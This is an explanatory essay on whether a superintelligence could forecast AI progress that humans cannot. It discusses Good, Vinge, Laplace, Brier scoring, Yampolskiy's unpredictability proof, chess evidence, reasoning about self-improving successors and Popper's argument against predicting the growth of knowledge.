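# Could a superintelligence forecast AI progress that humans cannot? The limits of predicting a technological singularity

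## What the claim says, and the ideas needed to judge it

AI forecasting means estimating what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do, and by when. Companies, governments and researchers plan around these estimates, which have a poor track record. Some early enthusiasts wrongly expected machines to outthink people before the end of the twentieth century. Recent errors have mostly been underestimates. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes contests, which the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt began in 2021, where experienced forecasters guessed too low about AI scores on hard tests and AI experts guessed even lower. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, calls predicting AI progress "notoriously difficult".

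Human limits may explain why people forecast AI progress badly. People see only part of the data, have little time to study it, and tend to expect the next decade to resemble the last. A superintelligence, meaning a system that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking, would not share those handicaps. But AI progress might be impossible for anyone to foresee, in which case a superintelligence would get it wrong too.

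### Three claims under one word

People who call AI progress "unpredictable" may mean any of three things. The weakest claim is that humans today, with the data and methods they have, cannot forecast AI breakthroughs. A long enough track record of forecasts could settle whether this is true.

A far stronger claim is that no forecaster could forecast AI progress, however clever or well informed. The philosopher Karl Popper and the physicist David Deutsch have both argued for a similar claim, reasoning that nobody can know a discovery before making it. We can't establish this claim from a record of human failure. For most of history nobody could predict when a comet would return, but astronomers can now predict the returns of Halley's comet decades ahead.

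Another claim is that nobody can predict what comes after a technological singularity, a supposed point at which AI-driven progress becomes so fast or so alien that ordinary expectations about the future fail. This claim concerns a single event and its aftermath, so it is compatible with excellent forecasts of everything up to the event, including its date. It is also unclear whether "nobody" includes a superintelligence. A superintelligence would already be past the singularity and might predict a good deal about what follows, even if humans living before the singularity could predict nothing.

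If no forecaster can foresee breakthroughs, then humans cannot either, but human inability does not prove that every other forecaster would fail. Much of the confusion in this debate comes from treating a list of bad human predictions as an argument about what any mind could know.

### Where the singularity comes from

The core of the idea comes from the statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could then design an even better one. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

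In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) built on Good and popularized the present use of the word "singularity". The word had appeared by 1958, when the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about ever-faster technology approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Vinge thought that von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind, whereas he considered the arrival of minds greater than human essential to the singularity, because it would be a moment "where our models must be discarded". He first noticed the problem among his fellow novelists, who tried to extrapolate carefully and ran into "an opaque wall across the future".

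Since then, people have used the word for many ideas. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) cites a count of nine overlapping theories. Three matter most here, and Eliezer Yudkowsky distinguished them in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. "Accelerating change" means that technology follows smooth curves, so one can predict fairly precisely when new inventions will arrive. "Event horizon", Vinge's sense, means that the future is unpredictable after the creation of a superhuman mind, because one would have to be as smart as that mind to know what it would do. "Intelligence explosion", Good's sense, means that each improvement in intelligence triggers further improvements.

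Yudkowsky pointed out that the strong versions of these ideas contradict each other. Anyone who extends today's curves to 2099 assumes there is no event horizon. So the singularity, taken as a single doctrine, cannot serve as evidence that AI is unforeseeable, because in one of its senses it is a theory of how to forecast AI.

"Singularity" also has a mathematical sense, in which a curve reaches infinity on a definite date. Genewein and colleagues note that people now use the word for any very rapid take-off of AI, including growth that never reaches infinity.

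### Four things to forecast

A forecaster can predict that a capability will come, when it will come, how it will work, or what will follow from it. A date forecast is about when the capability will come, and a content forecast is about what will be discovered or how an invention will work. Success at one of the four implies very little about the others. Good's paper is a fair illustration, since he tried all of them.

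Good believed that an ultraintelligent machine was more probable than not, which is still unsettled. He was wrong to expect it within the twentieth century. He guessed that the first such machine would probably incorporate "vast artificial neural circuitry". The leading AI systems of 2026 are artificial neural networks, so that guess looks good so far, although nobody can judge it fully until the machine exists. He declined to guess how later designs would work: "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" But he did predict that the machine would lead to an intelligence explosion and would be the last invention people need ever make.

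Good seems to have come closer on the "how" than on the "when", even though the "how" requires more detail and so might be expected to be harder.

In a 1983 article, as Fisher and Severini recount, Vinge was surer that the singularity would come than of the technical process that would bring it, which he thought nobody could yet predict. By 1993 he had four candidate routes: computers that "wake up", large networks that do the same, close links between computers and their users, and biological improvements to the human brain. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, basing these dates largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He also expected the triggering event to surprise people, perhaps even the researchers who caused it. These views are compatible, just as a seismologist can be confident that a fault will produce a large earthquake within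 a century without knowing the day.

### Laplace's intelligence

The most optimistic view of what a forecaster could achieve comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who wrote more than two centuries ago. In *Essay on probabilities*, he held that every event follows from the state of the world before it. He imagined an intelligence that knew all the forces of nature and the position of everything in it at one instant, and could do the calculation. For such an intelligence "nothing would be uncertain", and it would see the future as plainly as the past.

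Laplace's best example was comets. The one that appeared in 1456 terrified Europe. Edmond Halley later recognised it in the records of 1531, 1607 and 1682, and announced its return for the end of 1758 or the beginning of 1759. Alexis Clairaut then worked out how Jupiter and Saturn would disturb its path, and predicted its closest approach to the sun to within about a month. The comet became predictable only because people had learned more, and Laplace concluded that probability is relative partly to our ignorance and partly to our knowledge. He still thought that the human mind "will always remain infinitely removed" from the intelligence he had imagined.

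In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) say this picture underlies the common assumption that a superintelligence could do practically anything. They point out that a task can leave little room to improve on human performance for two reasons. It may be so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, as with tic-tac-toe, or so hard that no amount of intelligence helps much.

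Current definitions of superintelligence describe something far less capable than the intellect Laplace imagined. Genewein and colleagues at DeepMind set an unusually high bar, requiring a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. They still call it "neither omniscient nor omnipotent". Several of the limits they list directly affect forecasting. Measurements have finite precision, some problems need too much computation or have no computable answer, and experiments that nobody can simulate well enough have to run at the speed of the physical world. They admit that it is hard to tell from such limits whether a given feat is possible. Most of the disagreement about predicting AI concerns abilities that lie between those of their superintelligence and those of Laplace's.

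### Reducible and irreducible uncertainty

Statisticians distinguish reducible (epistemic) uncertainty, which more data, computing or understanding would remove, from irreducible (aleatoric or aleatory) uncertainty, which would remain even for the best possible forecaster. Someone who claims that no forecaster could foresee AI breakthroughs is saying that the uncertainty about them is mostly irreducible.

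It is hard to tell whether uncertainty is aleatory (due to chance) or epistemic (due to missing knowledge). *Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009), a paper on engineering risk, distinguishes the two by whether the modeller sees a way to reduce the uncertainty. This definition is practical, but it makes the label depend on the modeller. A medieval observer of comets, who saw no way to reduce the uncertainty about them, would have called it aleatory.

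Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, make the same point about social science. They trace prediction error to an imperfect model, a mismeasured outcome, and missing or badly measured inputs, and call whatever error is left irreducible. Nobody can observe the irreducible error directly, because nobody can be sure of having removed the other three kinds. So "unpredictable" always means unpredictable from a given set of information. Forecasts of AI progress have plenty of all three reducible kinds of error, because there is no settled theory of how computing power turns into ability, people disagree about what would count as superintelligence, and outsiders cannot see much of what the leading laboratories measure.

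However, more data does not always reduce uncertainty, even when that uncertainty is reducible. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves this with a small construction, which can be pictured as two machines and a hidden switch. The first machine tosses a fair coin repeatedly, whatever the switch's position. The second displays the switch's position. A forecaster has to predict what the second machine shows but may watch only the first. After a million tosses, the forecaster still has even odds of being right, though one look at the second machine would remove the uncertainty. Young therefore distinguishes uncertainty that more of the same data can reduce from uncertainty that only data from a different source can reduce.

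Forecasters of AI may sometimes be in this position. If a new kind of system works on different principles from current ones, another year of test scores from current systems may not help predict how it will perform, while one experimental run could help a lot. An outsider with only the test scores might easily mistake this lack of information for irreducible chance.

### Putting numbers on it

Arguments about predictability are vague without a way to grade forecasts. The usual measure is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau introduced in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). He wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by stating something other than what they believed. In its common modern form, the score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if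 it does not. Lower scores are better. If someone gives a 5% chance to an event that then happens, the score is (0.05 − 1)², or 0.9025, close to the worst possible score of 1. If the event does not happen, the same forecast scores 0.0025.

Now suppose that an event has a true chance p, and that a forecaster states a probability f. The average score to expect is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p).

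The right-hand side has two terms. The term (f − p)² is the penalty for stating the wrong probability, and a better forecaster can reduce it to zero. The term p(1 − p) does not contain f, so no forecast can change it. If the true chance is 70%, a forecaster who says 50% expects a score of 0.25, and one who says 95% expects 0.2725. A perfect forecaster says 70% and still expects 0.21, which is the floor for that event. In measurable terms, an event is "fundamentally unpredictable" if its floor is well above zero, because no further data or intelligence can lower it. The floor is highest, at 0.25, for a coin toss, and is about 0.01 for an event with a true chance of 1%. For Laplace's intelligence, every event has a chance of 0 or 1, so the floor is always zero.

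The floor also depends on the question. Yan and Rahal note that the amount of irreducible error changes when we ask whether somebody will have a child instead of when, and that a person's vote is easier to predict for the next election than for one three elections away. The question of whether AI will ever reach some ability can therefore have a very different floor from the question of which year it will do so.

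A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as the stated probabilities imply. For example, about 70% of the events given a 70% chance should happen. Brier checked the calibration of 85 rain forecasts. When forecasters put the chance of rain between 80% and 100%, it rained half the time. This kind of error is reducible by definition, and forecasters can reduce it by adjusting their probabilities, without learning anything new about the weather.

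Calibration alone does not show skill, because a forecaster can be calibrated just by repeating the base rate, which is how often events of a given kind have happened in the past. In a set of ten forecasts that Brier printed, it rained three times. A forecaster with no skill who said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated and scored 0.21. (Brier's own figure is 0.42, since he added up the squared gaps for rain and for no rain.) Somebody who knew only the base rate might well have thought 0.21 was the lowest score possible, but the actual forecasts scored 0.095 on the same scale. Ten forecasts are very few, but they illustrate how people can mistake the limits of their own information for the limits of what can be predicted.

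A single surprise in AI is weak evidence that a forecast was bad. If an event truly had a 5% chance, even a perfect forecaster would get a score of 0.9025 one time in twenty. Many surprises are stronger evidence. If someone gives a 5% chance to each of a hundred independent events, about five should happen. If thirty happen, the stated probabilities were wrong, and that error is the reducible part of the score. But AI results are seldom independent. One unexpected advance can improve results on dozens of tests at once, so thirty surprises may all come from the same advance and should then count as one.

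Some of the events to be forecast have never happened, so they have no base rate. Genewein and colleagues observe that there is no historical precedent for AI systems improving themselves in a runaway loop, and so no data to fit a forecasting model to. Forecasters therefore lack their easiest starting point, but this does not show that the floor of irreducible uncertainty is high. Sport has plenty of base rates and still has a high floor, because leagues go to great lengths to match their teams evenly, as Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* points out. By contrast, the same essay suggests that someone who really understood both AI and economics might face almost no irreducible uncertainty about a question such as whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050. That is a conjecture, and it would be wrong if the answer depended on a close election or a war.

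## Whether a lesser mind can predict a greater one

Even someone who understood today's AI perfectly might be unable to predict what a much smarter AI would do. Vinge ran into this problem when writing fiction. He never wrote his planned sequel to "Bookworm, Run!", which would have been about the first human with amplified intelligence. When he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell replied: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, quotes his account. An author can describe a character stronger than any reader, but has to think of a brilliant plan before writing it down.

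In his 1993 essay, Vinge gave this as a reason for the "opaque wall". Animals mostly adapt at the speed of natural selection, whereas people can try out possibilities in their heads thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations much faster still would leave people about where animals are now. Vinge worried more, though, about minds better than ours in kind, as ours are better than a dog's, and thought these would be the hardest to foresee. He doubted that a dog's mind, run very fast through a thousand years of a dog's experience, would arrive at any human insight.

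Five years later, replying to critics in *Singularity*, Vinge (1998) put the claim more modestly, saying that superhuman intelligence would bring progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He left open what the world would look like afterwards, but said he enjoyed speculating about it and thought some scenarios more likely than others, so he was not claiming that nobody can know anything about it.

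### What Yampolskiy's proof rules out

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy tried to turn the intuition into a theorem. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, argues that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system, even knowing its final goals. The proof is short:

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
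2. That person can then make the same decisions.
3. So the person is as intelligent as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is, by definition, more intelligent than any person.
5. The supposition is therefore false.

For the proof to work, "accurately" has to mean that the person predicts every decision correctly. Someone who predicted nine decisions in ten could not match the superintelligence's performance, because the tenth might be the one that mattered, so there would be no contradiction. The proof therefore rules out only perfect prediction. Yampolskiy accepts this, writing that statistical predictions can still be better than random.

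The argument that anyone who can predict a mind's decisions could make equally good ones assumes that the person works out the predictions unaided. Someone who is bad at chess can still find out what a chess program will play by running a second copy, provided that neither copy uses randomness. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* accordingly says that people cannot predict a superhuman program's exact moves "without machine aid". A reader's comment on that entry points out that one could even do the program's calculations by hand, though the commenter admits that this would take impossibly long. The uncertainty about the moves is therefore reducible, but people lack the computing power to reduce it themselves.

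Step 3 also fails when greater intelligence would not change the decision, as in tic-tac-toe. Arbital limits the principle to domains too complicated for perfect play.

The contradiction comes from comparing a superintelligence with people. The proof does not rule out one superintelligence predicting another of equal ability. Yampolskiy's result limits what a lesser mind can know about a greater one, so it does not support the claim that some events are unpredictable to every forecaster.

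### Moves and results in chess

Chess programs have been better than every human for about twenty years, so chess offers a way to measure how well a weaker mind can predict a stronger one. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) compared the moves of online players with those of Stockfish, one of the strongest programs. Stockfish chose the same move as the human in about 37% of positions for the weakest of three groups of players and about 45% for the strongest. So a player in the top group who guessed that Stockfish would choose the same move he would make himself would be right about 45% of the time, compared with 5% for a random guess in a position with 20 legal moves.

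Yampolskiy suggests, as a rule of thumb, that surprise grows in proportion to the gap in intelligence. Chess evidence only partly supports this. Stronger humans do agree with Stockfish more often, but *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young et al., 2020) tested 15 versions of Stockfish that searched to different depths and found that the stronger versions generally matched human moves better, even those of fairly weak players. A weak player's choice is therefore, if anything, a better guide to what a strong version of Stockfish will play than to what a weak version will. This may be because good players tend to converge on the same good moves, while bad players make different mistakes.

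People can fail to guess the moves that win games. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) gave four grandmasters chess puzzles illustrating ideas that AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, seemed to use and people did not. The grandmasters matched AlphaZero's choice in 0%, 25%, 33% and 38% of the puzzles. After studying its calculations, they scored between 42% and 58% on new puzzles built on the same ideas. Each grandmaster saw only 36 to 48 puzzles in total, and the difficulty varied, so the size of the gain is uncertain. But all four improved, which suggests that a lesser mind can get better at predicting a greater one by studying it.

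Predicting the winner of a chess game is far easier than predicting the moves. A person playing Stockfish cannot foresee its moves but can easily foresee that it will win (If Anyone Builds It, *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*). The winner becomes more predictable as the gap in chess ratings grows. According to Tang and colleagues, a player rated 200 points above an opponent wins about 75% of the time. The standard rating formula gives about 91% for a gap of 400 points and 99% for 800, counting a draw as half a win. If we ignore draws, the best Brier score a forecaster can expect from the ratings alone improves from about 0.19 at a 200-point gap to about 0.01 at 800. The forecaster can make these predictions from the players' past results without knowing the rules of chess.

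A forecaster can be unsure of a chess program's moves and still be confident that it will win, even though the moves produce the result. The Arbital entry on *Vingean uncertainty* explains this by comparing two programs. Suppose that a forecaster gives a probability to each move open to Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. An imaginary program, "RandomBlue", picks its moves at random using exactly those probabilities. The forecaster has the same expectations about each program's next move, but expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. A surprising move from Deep Blue probably has a strength that the forecaster missed, while the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

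Vingean uncertainty means being less sure of a smarter agent's actions but more sure of where they will lead. In chess, it arises because people cannot work out everything that follows from the rules. A mind that could do so would see which moves win without relying on Deep Blue's reputation. Everyone else can treat Deep Blue's skill as evidence about consequences they have not calculated.

### Predicting from goals

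The philosopher Nick Bostrom answered Vinge with a similar argument on a larger scale, in a comment that Yampolskiy quotes. People will create the first superintelligences, or perhaps become them, and so can influence what those minds value. A superintelligence would have the technology to make the world conform to its values. Bostrom thought that the plausible values were probably few, because they would be the values of influential people at the time. Each value defines an "attractor", a state of the world that contains as much as possible of what the superintelligence values. A forecaster could then predict, without foreseeing any of the steps, that the world will settle into one of these states.

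Predicting what a smarter system will achieve from its goal works only if the forecaster knows the goal. Deep Blue's programmers knew what counted as winning and had built the program to win. Yampolskiy objects that in most real cases people may know a system's goal only in vague terms, such as making the world better. Bostrom allowed that a serious mistake could produce a superintelligence with values that nobody intended. Even if a forecaster knew that a superintelligence wanted as much pleasure in the universe as possible, they would still have to work out which arrangement of matter produces the most. Bostrom's reply therefore supports conditional forecasts about what a superintelligence would do if it had certain values, and their accuracy depends on how well the forecaster knows those values.

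Some predictions do not depend on an agent's goals. The physicist Michael Nielsen, whom Yampolskiy also quotes, proposed using the laws of physics to exclude possibilities. However clever an agent is, we can be confident that it will not turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. Other predictions rely on some means being useful for almost any goal. *Vingean uncertainty* describes someone who finds an alien machine with superconducting cables and could infer that they carry electricity efficiently, without knowing what the electricity is for. Both kinds of prediction are sound but coarse, and neither gives a date.

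### What follows for the pace of AI

Like Vinge's wall, Yampolskiy's proof concerns only what happens once a superintelligence exists. It has no bearing on whether anyone could predict the AI progress that people and less capable AI systems make before then.

People may lose their ability to predict AI systems gradually. Yampolskiy notes that the developers of narrow systems such as Deep Blue and AlphaZero already could not say which moves their programs would make. If an AI system becomes better than people at one part of AI research, people may no longer be able to guess its specific ideas in that part, while still following the rest.

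Greater intelligence would not by itself make a superintelligence good at predicting human researchers. In tests by Tang and colleagues, Maia-2, a program trained on human games, predicted human chess moves correctly about 52% to 54% of the time. Stockfish, a stronger player, was right at most 45% of the time because its skill at chess did not make up for a lack of data about how people play. A superintelligence forecasting human-led AI progress would likewise need to know a good deal about the people and companies involved.

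Once superintelligences do the research, the proof limits forecasts of what they will design more than forecasts of when AI will reach a given level of ability. A new design is like a move in chess, and reaching that level is like the result. Almost anyone can predict that Stockfish will beat a beginner, but it is much harder to predict whether it will need 15 moves or 40. Skill also produces a win only where one is possible, and a program left with only its king cannot checkmate anyone. Similarly, a forecaster can be confident that a superintelligence would be good at improving AI without knowing how much improvement is possible or how long the necessary experiments would take.

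### The same problem for each successor

A superintelligence might not be the end of the line. In the intelligence explosion that Good and Vinge expected, each new mind would be to its maker roughly what the first superintelligence was to us. Fallenstein and Soares (2015), in *Vingean Reflection*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that a self-improving agent has to reason about its smarter successors in abstract terms. If it could predict their actions in detail, it would already be as smart as they are. So a superintelligence that saw past the wall facing humans would meet another one further on, for as long as each generation could build a better one. (Whether a mind can fully predict even itself is a separate problem.)

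A designer is in a better position than an outsider, because it chooses how its successor will work. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to planning a drive to an unfamiliar city. The driver chooses the route beforehand and trusts her later self to manage the details. Making such trust rigorous has proved difficult. An agent that approves whatever its successor can prove to be safe has to believe that anything provable by its own methods is true. But by Löb's theorem, a result in logic, a formal system that could prove this about itself could prove anything, including contradictions. An agent that instead trusts its future selves without any such justification can put off a task forever, always expecting to do it later.

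Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, avoid Löb's theorem by studying agents that reason with probabilities. They look for properties that "tile", meaning that an agent with them does not want to change them. If each generation passes a property to the next, the first designer can predict that the hundredth generation will have it without foreseeing anything that generation will do. Their simplest theorem covers an agent that settles all its behaviour in advance, so it never has to trust a successor it cannot predict. Another theorem allows separate decisions, but assumes that they never work against each other. Demski and colleagues admit that this comes close to assuming that the agent's decisions are good. They present the results as sketches.

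Proofs about particular changes are easier to obtain. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes programs that may modify themselves only with a formal proof for each change, verified by a small trusted checker. In one demonstration, the checker accepts a change that makes a number multiply the numbers after it, so that "(2 3 4)" gives 24. It accepts the change because existing expressions keep their results, so "(+ 1 2)" still gives 3. It rejects a change that would double every numerical result. A designer using this method can know that a successor will still do what the old version did, without simulating its behaviour. But the proof does not show how much more capable the successor will be, which is what a forecaster of AI progress most wants to know.

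That forecast is easiest when the successor is a larger version of a familiar system. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg observe that strong AI systems tend to improve steadily as some setting is increased, such as the amount of training data, computing time or search depth. A programmer who lets Stockfish search more deeply can expect it to play better without foreseeing its new moves, and can roughly measure the improvement by playing a few hundred test games against the old version. A superintelligence could do the same for successors built on its own principles, especially if it could test small ones first. If a successor used a new principle, the superintelligence would have no earlier results to extrapolate from, and it might not yet know the principle.

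## Whether a discovery can be foreseen before it is made

No forecaster, however intelligent, can describe a discovery in full before it is made, because working out the full description would be making the discovery. Karl Popper built a general argument on this observation in the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*. His argument is the best-known reason for thinking that no mind could foresee breakthroughs in AI.

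### Popper's five steps

Popper used "historicism" for theories that claim to have found the laws of history and so to know what must come next. Karl Marx's theory, in which capitalism has to break down into socialism, was one of his main examples. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, sets out the argument against all such theories in five steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
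2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no theoretical history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. So historicism, which aims at such a theory, collapses.

McDonough illustrates the third step with Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation because population was growing and resources were finite. Malthus used the best science of his day, but he could not know what people would later learn about growing food and limiting births.

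The argument depends mostly on step 2, which Popper found convincing in itself. If knowledge grows at all, he wrote in the preface, then "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow" (quoted by the blogger naimisha_forest in *Can we predict the future course of history?*). Popper admitted that this was not a logical proof, but he offered one elsewhere, about whether a scientist or a calculating machine can predict its own future results.

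The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre made the same point with a story in *After Virtue* (1981). Two people in the Old Stone Age are discussing the future, and one predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first describes a rim, spokes and a hub, then realises that nobody will invent the wheel, because he has just invented it. Dallas Baptist University's study outline, *After Virtue, 3rd edition*, lists new concepts as one of MacIntyre's four sources of unpredictability in human affairs, along with people's uncertainty about their own future decisions, the game-like way they deal with one another, and pure accident. MacIntyre added that people can often explain an innovation afterwards even though nobody could have predicted it.

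McDonough traces step 2 to another of Popper's beliefs, that the world is less like a clock than a cloud, and that even clocks may be more like clouds than they seem. If so, some uncertainty about the future is irreducible. But the wheel story doesn't depend on this belief, because the Stone Age forecaster would have the same problem in a deterministic world.

### What the premise rules out

By definition, people cannot know today what they will only learn tomorrow. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* argues that Popper got his conclusion by defining future knowledge as whatever we do not know now. The essay compares him to a professor who tells a class that they will get some exam questions wrong, because nobody can know the answers to questions they don't know the answers to. The professor's reason is true, but it does not show that the exam contains any such questions, just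 as Popper's definition does not show that the future contains discoveries nobody expects. The essay still considers such discoveries likely, because so many past discoveries surprised everyone. Step 2 is therefore a reasonable conclusion from experience, which can hold more strongly in some fields than in others.

Popper's use of "anticipate" makes his claim much stronger than the truism, since people can anticipate a discovery without being able to state it. Mises Wire mentions, though its argument does not rely on it, that some people at the beginning of the twentieth century predicted television without understanding how to build a set. MacIntyre's Stone Age forecaster had to invent the wheel only because his prediction was so detailed. Without inventing anything, he could have predicted that people would find an easier way to move heavy loads.

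Mathematicians can sometimes prove that a solution exists without finding it. In the board game Hex, two players take turns placing stones, and each tries to connect a different pair of opposite sides. The mathematician John Nash proved that the first player can always win. Draws are impossible in Hex, so one of the players must have a winning strategy. If the second player had one, the first player could make any opening move and then copy that strategy, since an extra stone never hurts. Both players would then win, which is impossible. The proof does not show what the winning moves are, and people still do not know them for large boards.

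People can also know in advance that some discoveries will never be made. Ten items can be arranged in 3,628,800 different orders. A method that sorts them by comparing two at a time can at best halve the number of remaining orders with each comparison. Twenty-one comparisons can distinguish only 2,097,152 orders, so no such method, including those nobody has thought of yet, can be guaranteed to sort ten items in fewer than 22 comparisons.

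The date of a discovery can be predictable too. Suppose a lock has 10,000 possible combinations and a thief tries 1,000 an hour without repeating any. The thief doesn't know the combination, but knows the lock will open within ten hours and has an even chance of opening within five. This forecast uses only the size and speed of the search. With nine friends and nine copies of the lock, the thief could divide up the combinations and finish within an hour.

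Most research is harder to date because nobody knows how many combinations there are, or whether any of them works. The mathematician Carl Siegel recalled attending a lecture around 1920 in which David Hilbert guessed when three famous problems would be solved. Hilbert hoped to live to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He thought that the youngest people in the room might see a proof of Fermat's last theorem, and that nobody present would see a proof that 2 to the power of √2 is transcendental (not a solution of any polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients). Rodion Kuzmin proved that 2 to the power of √2 is transcendental in 1930. Fermat's last theorem wasn't proved until the 1990s, when the Riemann hypothesis was still open. Hilbert knew exactly what had to be proved in each case, and he was probably as able as anyone alive to judge how hard it would be. His mistakes show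 that dating a discovery can be very difficult even for an expert, but not that it is logically impossible. A mathematician with a better sense of which methods were about to work might have done better.

People can forecast even the content of a discovery when somebody has already had the idea but nobody has confirmed it. The physicist David Deutsch, who takes much of his philosophy from Popper, gave an example from Jules Verne in *Against Bayesianism*, an interview with the podcaster Joe Walker. When Verne wrote *Twenty Thousand Leagues Under the Seas*, around 1870, people did not know whether the South Pole lay on land or on frozen sea. Verne reasoned that there had to be a continent there, because icebergs break off from glaciers, glaciers form on land, and the far south has many more icebergs than the far north. Explorers confirmed this decades later. Good's guess about neural circuits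 was similar, since by 1965 researchers had been building simple neural networks for years.

The wheel story applies only to ideas that nobody has had yet. If the next AI breakthrough will come from an idea already in some neglected paper, a forecaster can in principle pick it out, or at least assign probabilities to the candidates.

### Nuclear energy, from 1900 to 1945

Deutsch distinguishes prediction, which follows from a good explanation, from prophecy, which claims to know something about the future that depends on knowledge nobody has yet. He calls an explanation good if it is hard to alter while still accounting for the facts. Astronomers can predict the orbit of Mars because the laws of motion explain it. Their prediction would fail if people learned how to move Mars and decided to do so, but that would take an extreme change in human affairs.

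Deutsch's main example of the limits of prediction is a forecaster in 1900 who wants to know how people will produce energy in the twentieth century. Scientists had only just discovered radioactivity, and nobody knew that it could provide power. To predict nuclear energy, Deutsch argues, the forecaster would have needed knowledge that did not exist, which is a contradiction. He then supposes that someone magically tells the forecaster about nuclear power. The forecaster might conclude that people would burn much less coal and oil after about 1950, and that carbon dioxide would not build up in the air. This would be wrong, because an environmental movement turned many people against nuclear energy. New knowledge and new mistakes both change what happens next, so knowing about one discovery isn't enough to know its consequences.

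The second half of this example is stronger than the first. Predicting in 1900 that people would one day get energy from atoms involves no contradiction, because it requires knowing much less than how to build a reactor. Forecasters at the time had too little evidence for it. Some of that evidence arrived in 1903, when Pierre Curie and Albert Laborde measured the heat that radium gives off and found that it could melt its own weight of ice in about an hour, and keep doing so. More statistics about coal would never have revealed this. As in Young's example of the two machines, the uncertainty was reducible, but only with data from a different source.

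Eleven years after that measurement, H. G. Wells published *The World Set Free* (1914), a novel in which aeroplanes drop "atomic bombs" on cities. Wells drew on *The Interpretation of Radium*, a book by the chemist Frederick Soddy about the energy inside atoms. Nobody then knew how to release that energy, and the neutron, which proved essential, was not discovered until 1932. Wells correctly foresaw atomic bombs, but his go on exploding for days, which real ones do not, and he set his atomic war in the 1950s, about a decade too late.

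A single well-founded forecast is enough to show that someone can foresee an invention before knowing its mechanism. Wells's forecast was well founded because physicists had already measured the energy and lacked only a means of releasing it. His success is poor evidence that novelists forecast well, since he made many predictions.

Leo Szilard, a physicist who had read the novel, worked out part of the mechanism in 1933. He realised that if a neutron could make an atom release two more neutrons, each of these could do the same to another atom, and the reaction would grow very fast. He did not yet know which element would behave this way. After other scientists discovered in 1938 that uranium atoms can split, Szilard helped warn the US government in a 1939 letter that a bomb might be possible. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It, points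 out that he could not have added that the first bomb would be ready to test in six years. The page concludes that even the first person to see that a technology is possible cannot predict exactly when it will arrive.

Forecasts of when the atomic bomb would arrive improved quickly, though they were not accurate to the year. By the summer of 1941, a British government committee known as MAUD judged that the material for a first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943. The first test took place in July 1945, so the committee was about a year and a half too early. It could give a date because physicists had by then estimated how much uranium a bomb would need and considered how to separate it. The remaining uncertainty was partly political and financial, since the date also depended on how soon a government would pay for enormous factories.

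However, people close to an invention can still misjudge when it will arrive. If Anyone Builds It gives the example of Wilbur Wright, who was discouraged by his experiments and said that powered flight was a thousand years away. He and his brother flew about two years later.

### How much of the future Popper left open

Popper thought that some forecasts about society were possible. In the preface, as naimisha_forest quotes it, he said that economists could predict "that certain developments will take place under certain conditions", and that such predictions were a good way to test theories. He claimed only that nobody can predict history to the extent that the growth of knowledge influences it. McDonough gives the example of an economist who knows the state of the US economy in detail and predicts how a specific tax cut will affect growth over the next year. The economist cannot do the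 same for fifty years ahead, because too much will have changed.

This exemption helps AI forecasters less than it might seem to, because AI progress consists largely of the growth of knowledge and so is close to the centre of what Popper thought unpredictable. The exemption does cover progress that needs no new ideas. If a company knows how to train a certain kind of system and is building a computer ten times larger, a forecast of what the larger system will do is a prediction of what happens under stated conditions. Logic cannot settle how much of AI progress is of this kind, so forecasters have to find out from the record.

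Popper's followers disagree about how widely his argument applies. Brett Hall, whose podcast explains Deutsch's ideas, held that all predictions involving people are prophecies. The blogger Vaden Masrani replied in *Can We Predict Human Behaviour?* that Popper's third step concerns only "the future course of human history", and that people successfully predict each other's behaviour all the time. For example, a tenant who stops paying rent can predict that the landlord will be upset.

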